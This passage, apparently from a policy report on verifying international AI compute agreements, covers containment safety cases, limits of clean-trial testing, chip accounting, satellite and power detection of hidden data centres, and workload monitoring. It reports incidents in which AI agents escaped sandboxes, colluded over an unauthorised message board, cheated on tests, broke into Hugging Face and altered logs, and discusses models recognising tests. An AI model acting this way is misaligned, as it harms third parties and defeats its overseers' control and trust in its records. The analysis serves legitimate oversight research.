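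If a challenge succeeds, the operator has to improve the safeguard or make a weaker claim. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, say that the finished case should be "indefeasible", which means roughly that no remaining doubt could overturn it.

Bloomfield and Rushby have long worked on assurance for critical systems such as aircraft flight controls, where the safety case is the last of eight steps. Engineers first describe the system's surroundings, say what the system should do, look for hazards and write safety requirements. They then check that the requirements cover all the hazards, specify how the system will work and verify that the finished system meets the requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby say that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of verification. Investigators have traced the failures to the earlier check on the requirements,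 as in the fatal Boeing 737 crashes, where nobody had dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor.

If AI containment is similar, inspectors should worry more about whether the cable is the only way out than about measuring it precisely.

AI also makes verification harder, because nobody understands a trained model well enough to say what it will do in every circumstance. A general-purpose model makes the earlier steps hard too, since its developer doesn't know where people will use it. When engineers can't fully trust a component, they normally add one they can trust, such as a simple guard that checks what the first one does. Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of this approach in the company and national AI frameworks they examined in 2024. The frameworks relied on trying to provoke bad behaviour and on further adjusting the model, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to a fox guarding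 a henhouse.

A data centre is a single known place, so assessors have a reasonable chance of listing its hazards. This is a good reason to base a containment level on the building, the network and the staff, and to give little weight to the model's good behaviour.

### What testing can show

Suppose that evaluators give a model 300 tasks in a sealed environment and it never tries to get out. If it tries in a fraction p of all tasks, the chance of seeing no attempts in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean result would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

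(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

So 300 clean trials support only the conclusion that the model tries to escape in fewer than 1 per cent of tasks. That would just reach the rate for SIL 2:

| Level | Failure rate must be below | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

Even SIL 4 would be far too weak for a busy data centre. If a site runs a million tasks a year and the operator wants to expect fewer than one escape attempt in that time, evaluators need about three million trials without an attempt. In general, they need three times as many such trials as the real tasks they want to cover. Aviation has the same problem on a larger scale. Regulators usually want catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours, and showing that by testing alone would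 take about 340,000 years of flying without such a failure.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. The second assumption fails if a model behaves differently when tested. Suppose it recognises 90 per cent of its tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 30 of the 300 trials are evidence of how it acts when it doesn't recognise a test, so the bound rises from 1 per cent to about 10 per cent. If it recognises every test, even a million clean trials give no bound. Evaluators rarely know how many tests a model has recognised, so they can't simply correct the bound.

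miclchen, in *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, cites the International AI Safety Report 2026 as noting that models more commonly tell tests from real use. The problem was already the main disagreement when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 in March. METR thought that the model's awareness of being tested might weaken Anthropic's assessment of its alignment.

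Tests of a physical barrier are more robust, because a cable's capacity doesn't depend on how the model behaves. But the 3/n rule assumes that failures are random, while an attacker looks for the weakest point. A barrier that has withstood 300 attempts by ordinary testers can still fail the first time a skilled attacker tries it.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, the company's models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents, which are copies of a model working on separate tasks, were mainly trying to cheat on the test.

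METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated how the agents behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes helped each other through an unauthorised message board, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

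A few days earlier, OpenAI could have presented a fairly convincing safety case. It had tested and validated the sandbox, and it monitored its models' written reasoning in many frontier training runs and most internal use of coding agents. But the agents combined previously unknown flaws in a service that the sandboxes could reach, and the monitors weren't running on these tests. An inspector would have had to ask which activities the monitoring left out.

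The incident also shows how badly the assumptions behind 3/n can fail. The agents shared discoveries, so their 1,200 runs were far from being 1,200 independent trials. Of the tasks they discussed on the message board, 93 per cent were among the 198 (out of 898) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Evaluators who used only solvable tasks might have seen almost none of this behaviour. OpenAI later found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. Good results from the public product would therefore have been poor evidence of how the same model behaved inside the company.

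People also missed warnings. A team at OpenAI noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how serious it was, and the tests resumed. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in.

Inspectors would also need records that the model can't change. Greenblatt reports that more than 7 per cent of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained false outputs that agents had produced on purpose. The false outputs the investigators saw were easy to notice. Agents also altered some other logs, but the investigators did not see them change the original source of the transcripts. A more capable model might be able to change it, so an operator should keep the master copy on a system the model can't reach.

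OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This claim is plausible, but it comes only from OpenAI, which had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. The outside investigators' agreement with OpenAI did not let them assess how well the safeguards worked. Only three investigators took part, and they spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to beSpacific (2026), which reprinted the start of their report.

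The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents of this kind systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated in depth. A treaty could require both.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Trying to open an outside web page from inside the test environment would probably have revealed the connection.

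Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It missed a fourth case from January, which it found only in August while gathering transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity. An operator that reports no known escapes should therefore have to report how many records it searched and how it searched them.

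### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has examined Anthropic's safety arguments several times, and has repeatedly agreed with the conclusion but found fault with the evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is close to a safety case. Its misalignment section makes eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and lists the ways the argument could fail. For example, models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

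METR responded in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

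An argument that rests on a model's limited capability may not hold for the next model. It is also of little use for the upper containment levels, which exist for models capable enough to be dangerous.

Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's internal report, which included examples left out of the public version. Those examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A foreign government with only the public version would have come away too optimistic. The review was fairly light, since they worked only from the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but allowed the review to appear without redactions.

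In an earlier review, published in May, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's report alone, but agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

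By November METR had much more access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. The companion piece, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explains that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from what outsiders could see, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR listed the kinds of evidence removed, but readers still have to trust its judgement of that evidence.

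### Embedded evaluators

METR got this access under an arrangement that Anthropic's chief executive had proposed in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Every frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, as the first step in a wider plan to slow AI development. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training methods as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

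Embedded evaluators could have caught several of the failures above, because they can ask which tests are unmonitored or read a warning that a team failed to pass on. They are also present between model releases, which matters because OpenAI's agents caused trouble in internal testing, long before any inspection tied to a release would have happened.

Anthropic committed to independent evaluation without waiting for other companies. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish all its safety information, partly because some would help malicious actors, so it wants evaluators to see the information and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the first team has six people.

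*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can redact information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. For the assessment METR published in November, Anthropic could redact any non-public information.

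Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too little independence, and Anthropic can take back whatever authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. METR has also criticised Anthropic's evidence in public, which counts against the charge that it is merely a friendly reviewer. The point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority, which a bank cannot do to its government supervisors.

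The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). A company could not dismiss them so easily. But China might find an American official's assurances about an American company even less convincing than METR's, and the US government would have the same doubts about assurances from Chinese officials at DeepSeek.

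A rival state would probably trust only evaluators it had helped to choose, such as its own inspectors or people from a third country whom both sides accepted. These evaluators would need a legal right to stay and to choose which rooms, records and staff to examine. Their tests should be repeatable, so a second team could check a surprising result. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, thinks evaluators need repeatable tests and expertise as well as access.

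Anthropic would be very reluctant to give Chinese inspectors the access it gives METR, since it won't publish much of what METR sees even in summary. Inspectors who only check containment could manage with less access. They need to examine cables, doors, storage devices and access records, but can do most of this without seeing training code. Some of what they learn would still help a thief, particularly gaps in monitoring.

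This problem is smallest when a model has no outside connection, because inspectors can confirm that without learning how the operator watches for intruders. A model that serves customers online needs a connection, and its containment depends on the software and staff that decide what may pass through. A rival government would have to accept much weaker assurance unless evaluators it trusted could see those defences.

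## Counting chips and finding undeclared data centres

Inspectors can check containment only at data centres they know about. A compute agreement would also need a way to account for AI chips, including the millions that companies bought before anyone kept a register.

### From the factory to a declared site

New chips are the easier half of the problem because few plants make them. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that manufacturers register every high-performance AI chip as they make it. A central registry would record each chip's owner, location, transfers and declared purpose. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes random inspections of production lines to catch any factory that makes more chips than it registers. Inspectors could also compare the register with the factory's deliveries of high-bandwidth memory.

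After that, a chip often changes hands more than once. Some buyers deal directly with Nvidia, and others go through resellers or server makers such as Dell and Super Micro. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a chain of custody, in which the last recorded holder is responsible if a chip disappears. That gives each company a reason to check its customers. According to Astral Codex Ten, a buyer would need government permission to resell under Plan A. MIRI's draft requires 14 days' notice before chips move, which gives inspectors enough time to watch them leave one site and arrive at the next.

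At a declared site, inspectors can compare the chips they count with the number that should be there:

expected chips = chips at the last count + received − sent away − destroyed

Suppose a site had 20,000 H100s at the last count. It has since received 5,000, sent away 2,000 and destroyed 300, so it should have 22,700. If inspectors find 22,640, then 60 are missing. That is only about 0.3 per cent of the expected total, but at 40 per cent utilisation those 60 chips would pass MIRI's monitored threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about five days.

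Chip disposal needs its own check, such as the certified destruction in MIRI's draft, because an operator could report working chips as scrapped and move them elsewhere.

### How many chips to check

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists the documents an auditor could use to trace a single chip, including contracts, bills of lading, shipping manifests, transport logs and the data centre's intake records. Tracing every chip isn't feasible because the trail runs through too many intermediaries and jurisdictions, so the paper proposes tracing a random sample.

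How well sampling works depends on how many chips are missing. If a country has registered 2 million chips, auditors who want a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one missing chip need to check about

- 60 chips if 100,000 are missing
- 6,000 chips if 1,000 are missing
- 340,000 chips if 16 are missing.

Belfield thinks random audits would probably be enough, since a frontier training run needs a lot of chips. That is true for an agreement aimed at clusters of 100,000 chips, but MIRI's draft would need something close to a full count, because under it even an undeclared cluster slightly larger than 16 H100s is a violation.

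### Checking location from a distance

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) compares two ways to confirm where chips are. In the low-tech version, international inspectors visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. They could start immediately if governments let them in.

In the high-tech version, the chip reports its location. A server at a known place sends it a message, and the chip replies with a signature made with a secret key stored inside it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply proves little, because anyone can delay a message. Replies to several servers narrow down the area.

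If someone extracts the key from the chip, another device can sign the replies while the chip is on a different continent. Scher and Thiergart expect chips would need better protection against tampering before states could rely on this method. IAPS's *Compute Policy* describes a version that would work on existing chips and be "reasonably tamper-proof". That may be enough for export controls, but it is a modest standard for a treaty between rivals.

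The method also can't tell neighbouring buildings apart. Even a one-millisecond reply only places the chip within 100 kilometres, which Scher and Thiergart count as an advantage for privacy. The method would help show that a chip had not gone abroad, but not that it was in the declared data centre rather than an undeclared one across town, so inspectors would still need to visit.

### Chips that nobody declared

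A registry that opened tomorrow would have a backlog of existing chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how well a compute agreement could deal with both these chips and new ones. They divide enforcement into three problems: preventing violations at monitored sites, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden capacity.

They then sorted the measures in eight proposals into these groups and found 15 kinds for monitored sites, 11 for new chips and only 8 for hidden capacity. Two of the four proposals that set numerical limits, those by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Aguirre, include no measures for hidden capacity. Technical research often does not address this problem either. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), which describes a way to record what declared clusters compute, puts undeclared hardware "fully outside" its scope.

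Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden capacity is the first part of enforcement to fail as the compute needed for a violation falls. The other parts have a crude fallback. If inspectors can't tell what a monitored site is doing, they can cut its power, and if they can't track new chips, governments can stop the few factories that make them. Hidden data centres have no such fallback, because inspectors have to find a site before they can shut it down.

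If tracking of new chips worked perfectly, inspectors would only have to find the chips already hidden when the agreement began, and those would age and fall behind newer ones. But a government that expected an agreement could set chips aside in advance. AI Futures Project estimates, with 80 per cent confidence, that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This assumes that China began a year before the deal and that the United States carried out Plan A competently. A reader quotes the estimate in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*. Based on the world's stock at the end of 2025, that would be roughly 20,000 to 280,000 H100-equivalents.

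### What ownership records show

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to unnamed Chinese owners and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten call these units chips, but the 20.2 million total matches Epoch AI's count in H100-equivalents.

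Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* is a statistical estimate based on company disclosures, analysts' reports and news stories, not on tracing individual chips. It doesn't cover which countries the chips are in, and American companies often build data centres abroad. Epoch AI has identified the buildings for only about 15 per cent of the total. Some chips are also not where the sales records suggest. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025.

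The market's concentration would make a proper count easier. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google holds about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, so one company's records would cover some 5 million H100-equivalents. But about three quarters of Google's compute comes from chips it designs itself, so inspectors couldn't rely on Nvidia's sales records to count it.

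Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could identify most of the remaining owners, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this number as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The bound holds only if every known owner's chips are where the owner says they are, but a government planning to break an agreement could take chips from its own well-known companies.

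### What satellites can detect

Epoch AI looks for three features in satellite images of AI data centres: cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. Cooling equipment is the most useful for telling a data centre from other buildings, and it changes with the size of the data centre.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and fits into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. It needs rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers to remove the heat. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones, so rows of towers beside such a small building stand out.

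A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents, which draws about one megawatt, can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can detect most sites above 10 megawatts if nobody is hiding them, and that detection gets much worse below that size.

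The evidence for this 10-megawatt limit is thin, because it comes from a single test by the researcher Joshua Clymer of a program that classifies satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one, but there were only four of those, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could be lower. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge this, and add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can. The general pattern that larger sites are easier to detect is more certain than the exact limit, because it follows from their cooling equipment.

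The number of H100-equivalents that can run on 10 megawatts will also rise. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one Google site in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents using 237 megawatts for computing, and projects 904,000 using 395 megawatts in 2028. At the 2028 ratio, a 10-megawatt site would hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000. The building would look the same in satellite images, but it could break a limit in less than half the time.

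All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state does try, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger ones would be difficult to hide. They did not study concealment in much depth and describe the uncertainty as large.

### Electricity records and human sources

Data centres draw a lot of electricity day and night, while demand from most commercial buildings rises and falls. A utility could search its records for large, flat loads. At 10 megawatts, it would find data centres, but also cryptocurrency mines, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals. A 100-kilowatt data centre would have a demand similar to that of a medium-sized American business, of which there are millions.

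Some training runs use little power. Ansari cites a figure of about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day for BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, which is an average of only 150 kilowatts. Ansari also found no published study of how often inspectors monitoring power use would mistake other work for AI training. Inspectors would need that error rate to know how many factories they would have to visit for each undeclared data centre they found.

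A cluster can also share a grid connection with a larger user. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers American industrial sites that use at least 150 megawatts on average, where 20,000 chips drawing 30 megawatts would account for at most a fifth of the load. Electricity records also don't help if the site generates its own power, or if the state being inspected controls the utility and won't share them.

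Construction workers, technicians and suppliers can also provide evidence of an undeclared data centre, and an agreement could protect and reward those who report one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) points out that data centres contain many specialised components besides chips, so records from the suppliers of those components could also reveal a hidden site. Baker and colleagues think whistleblowers and chain-of-custody records could still work if a state divided its AI development among fairly small clusters. However, smaller sites employ fewer people and so have fewer potential witnesses.

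Large training runs also need frequent repairs. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) cite a Meta run on 16,384 H100s that had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. They find that underwater data centres would be easiest to detect during construction and maintenance, and that they are a less likely route for evasion than sites on land.

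Even with all these methods, some sites will escape notice. Permits are public in the United States and operators have no treaty to evade, yet 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that some data centres there are so obscure that no news story or database mentions them. Epoch AI also says that many sites under 100 megawatts could add up to significant compute.

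### How long a hidden site needs

Whether a missed site matters depends on how quickly it could break the agreement. At 10^15 operations per second per chip, roughly the speed of an H100, and 40 per cent utilisation, 1,000 chips would reach a limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days. 100,000 chips would take about 289 days to reach a limit of 10^27 FLOP.

| H100s | Power | Satellite detection without concealment | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
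|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Not feasible | 289 days | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Poor | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly works | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Works | 7 hours | 3 days | 289 days |

Someone who wanted to pass 10^27 FLOP within a year would need nearly 80,000 H100s. Inspectors using satellites would have a good chance of finding a site that big before the run finished. Passing 10^25 FLOP in a year takes about 800 H100s, and passing 10^24 takes about 80, which fit into ten ordinary AI servers, too few for a satellite to find.

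An agreement with a low limit therefore has to depend on chip accounting. Satellites, aircraft and electricity records can support it, but they miss sites that are easily large enough to break the limit. MIRI's draft partly reflects this, since it starts with a search for every cluster above 16 H100s rather than for large buildings. But its success would depend on how complete that first count was. If a government left 1,000 of its 2 million chips undeclared, its declaration would be 99.95 per cent accurate, but the government could still break the limit within a month.

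A higher limit is much easier to verify, but it allows more capable models. If states keep lowering the limit to offset better algorithms, they move from the bottom rows of the table, where outside detection works, towards the top, where it doesn't.

### Training spread over many sites

The calculation so far has assumed that all the chips are in one place, but they can be spread across several sites. Usually, each site trains its own copy of the model on different text, and the sites then combine their changes.

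Slow links between sites make it difficult to split training across them. For a model with 100 billion parameters, a full set of parameter changes at 16 bits each is 200 gigabytes, which takes 160 seconds to send over a 10-gigabit connection. If the sites exchange changes after every 10-second training step, their chips are idle 94 per cent of the time, but this falls to about 3 per cent if they exchange changes only once every 500 steps. The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which usually makes training less efficient. MIRI's proposed research ban covers this work because researchers keep finding ways to reduce that loss.

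Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with around 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres. They recommend tracking chips rather than looking for secret buildings, partly because many buildings can function as one data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten note, however, that while a cluster's distinctive training traffic normally stays on its internal network, a distributed run has to send some of it between sites, where an intelligence agency might notice it.

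It also creates more places for inspectors to stumble upon. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* estimates that an evader using "islands" of only 16 chips would need about 130 of them for a run of 10^26 FLOP, and that roughly 235,000 sites could host one. If inspectors choose n sites at random, and always recognise an island when they visit one, their chance of missing all 130 is approximately

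(1 − n ÷ 235,000)^130

To bring this down to 5 per cent, the inspectors would need about 5,400 inspections. At the paper's estimate of fewer than 3,000 a year, that would take about two years. The run would need nearly four years on H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, so the inspectors would probably find an island in time. Each extra host also adds people who could reveal the run.

The same calculation is much less encouraging for a limit of 10^24. Ten islands with a total of 160 H100s could reach it in about six months, and inspectors would need some 61,000 visits in that time for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. Slow links might double or triple the length of the run, but inspectors still couldn't make enough visits. Random inspections are therefore a reasonable defence only if the limit is high.

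### Is AI compute just computing?

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, objects more broadly that what people call AI is an outgrowth of distributed computing and relies on the same kinds of chips, networks and software that serve many other purposes. In his view, a government that tried to control AI through its hardware would have to control computing in general.

The largest training runs currently depend on accelerators that a few firms design and even fewer can make, and laptops and web servers are no practical substitute. Scher and Thiergart point out that US export controls already separate AI chips from other chips. An agreement could make the same distinction and exempt nearly all of the world's computers.

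The objection becomes stronger as the limit falls. A high-end gaming card from the H100's generation performs roughly a sixth as many 16-bit operations per second as the H100. Passing 10^27 FLOP in a year would take almost half a million of these cards, which would be extremely difficult to link together efficiently. Passing 10^24 in a year would take about 480, if the slower links allowed the same utilisation. Koopmanschap and Barten leave gaming cards and ordinary processors out of their analysis, but expect that better methods for training over slow connections will let more work run on such hardware. An agreement with a low limit might then have to require registration of gaming cards as well, which would make Mueller largely right.

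## Checking what declared chips are doing

Inspectors who have counted the chips at a declared site still don't know what the chips are computing. An operator could use the same 10,000 H100s to answer customers' questions, simulate the weather or train a forbidden model. Both MIRI's draft and Plan A let data centres keep running, so both need workload verification, which means checking what the chips are doing, ideally without learning the operator's secrets.

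### From a declaration to a rerun

The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit set out the basic method in 2023, in a paper on verifying rules for large training runs. He built on "proof of learning", an earlier technique for showing that a model came from a particular training process. As Ansari describes the two, and with some details filled in, a check would go like this:

1. The operator declares a training job, including its code, data, settings and starting weights.
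2. During the run, software on the chips saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals and computes a hash of each copy. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes it. The inspector receives the hashes but not the files.
3. Once the hashes are in, the inspector picks some of the intervals at random.
4. A computer cluster that both sides trust loads the saved weights from the start of each chosen interval and repeats the training up to the next saved copy.
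5. The inspector compares the result with the operator's hash or saved copy.

The order matters. If the inspector chose the intervals first, the operator could prepare honest records for those and invent the rest.

The comparison is difficult because chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Inspectors have to either tolerate small differences or reproduce the original conditions exactly. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, cite evidence that inference already gives identical results on the same hardware with the same software and batch size. They add that DeepSeek has published software that achieves this in a large production model, apparently with little loss of speed.

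A matching rerun shows that the operator described the job truthfully, but the job could still be illegal, so inspectors also have to add up its FLOP or test the resulting model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats this check as a separate goal. It also lists a further unsolved problem, which is how to recognise code and data designed to fool a partial rerun.

### What sampling catches

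Suppose a site produces 100,000 records a month, each covering the same amount of computation, and 1 per cent of them are false. By the same arithmetic as for testing models, if inspectors rerun 300 at random, their chance of picking at least one false record is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^300 ≈ 95 per cent

They would repeat only 0.3 per cent of the site's work, so a trusted cluster of about 30 similar chips could keep up with a site of 10,000. The cluster would need more chips if the model didn't fit into the memory of those 30.

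The records must be the same size, or inspectors must sample them in proportion to the computation they cover. Otherwise an operator could put a forbidden training run into a few very large records that a random sample would probably miss.

The calculation also assumes that every job leaves a record. If the operator trains a secret model on a tenth of the chips and records nothing, all the existing records are true, and the chance becomes

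1 − (1 − 0)^300 = 0

Rerunning all 100,000 records wouldn't help either. Inspectors therefore also have to check that the declared jobs account for everything the chips did.

At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 H100s perform about 10^25 FLOP in 30 days. An operator could declare nine tenths of that and claim that the chips ran at 36 per cent, which is believable. The undeclared tenth is 10^24 FLOP, enough to reach MIRI's strict threshold. To catch this, inspectors would have to know fairly precisely how fast the declared jobs should have run, and the operator could make this harder by declaring deliberately slow code. Baker and colleagues list this kind of estimate among the problems that still need research.

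### Six layers and four pessimistic assumptions

Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts for their July 2025 report, looked for ways to oversee work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. They propose six layers of verification:

| Layer | How it would reveal a violation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips log their own activity for confidential analysis | States may not trust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
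| Network taps | Devices record the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared jobs | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip |
| Analog sensors | Measurements such as power use show whether the declared jobs add up to the total | Needs new sensors and probably a separate trusted cluster |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report what they have seen | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
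| Interviews | Staff contradict each other or the records | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies collect evidence without the other state's help | Third parties can't easily check it |

Baker and colleagues think each layer could verify compliance by itself if states developed it fully, and that the six are largely independent. The technical layers seem a little less independent than that, because taps and sensors would both send their data to trusted clusters for analysis, and one flaw there could undermine both. The layers that rely on people could start much sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers have made substantial progress.

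Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also from July 2025, deliberately made the problem harder. They assumed that

- developers can split training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency
- algorithms improve quickly, so a given amount of compute produces much more capable models
- armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work
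- a future treaty might have to cover even that secret work.

Harack and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify compliance with rules on AI development and deployment in data centres. They think states could do so after five years of serious effort, and possibly sooner. One scheme would put specialised monitoring hardware in each data centre and send its records to a data centre that all parties had checked. The researchers expect little improvement for AI weapons, which move around and which armies won't open to inspection.

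Harack and colleagues count their five years from when governments start funding the work. An agreement signed before then would have to rely on cruder checks for a while. On their account, the one or two years Alexander allows for preparing Plan A's monitoring equipment look possible but optimistic.

### Measuring the current

A sensor clamped around a chip's power cable can measure the current without help from the chip or its owner. Training and inference draw current in different patterns, so a computer can learn to tell them apart.

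One approach is to train a classifier on examples of permitted and forbidden work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that Gargiulo and Kulp got 97 per cent accuracy this way in 2026, on types of model their classifier hadn't seen. Rahman and Tajdari got 98 per cent, but they used measurements from the chip itself. Both classifiers did worse against some disguises missing from their training examples. When the operator diluted a lightweight form of fine-tuning, detection fell to between 48 and 88 per cent in one study and to 43 per cent in the other. Gargiulo and Kulp raised detection to at least 98 per cent with another test that looks for each weight update.

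Kimpson instead recorded what the permitted work looks like and flagged anything different. The November 2026 trial used one Nvidia H200 and 23.4 hours of recordings. The permitted work was inference and idling, and the detector was given no examples of training to learn from. It still flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, under each of the five disguises tried. It also caught, typically within three seconds, all 188 episodes in which the operator had alternated training with inference.

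This is a strong result for a single chip, but monitoring a data centre would be harder. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, though one alarm isn't much to base a rate on.

A dishonest operator could also interfere with the recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the about 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed every window of one disguised training run. It still raised no alarm on permitted work and flagged ordinary training, so an inspector who tested it on those two would have thought it was working. Inspectors would need control of the machine while they made these recordings.

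Kimpson didn't test the detector against an operator who adjusts the disguise to beat it. None of the permitted work was training, so the method suits a site where all training is banned better than one licensed to train, where the monitor would have to distinguish one training run from another.

### Watching the cables

Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a gateway device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device hashes everything that passes and sends only the hashes to the inspector. The inspector can later ask the operator to produce the data behind any hash and rerun the job that generated it.

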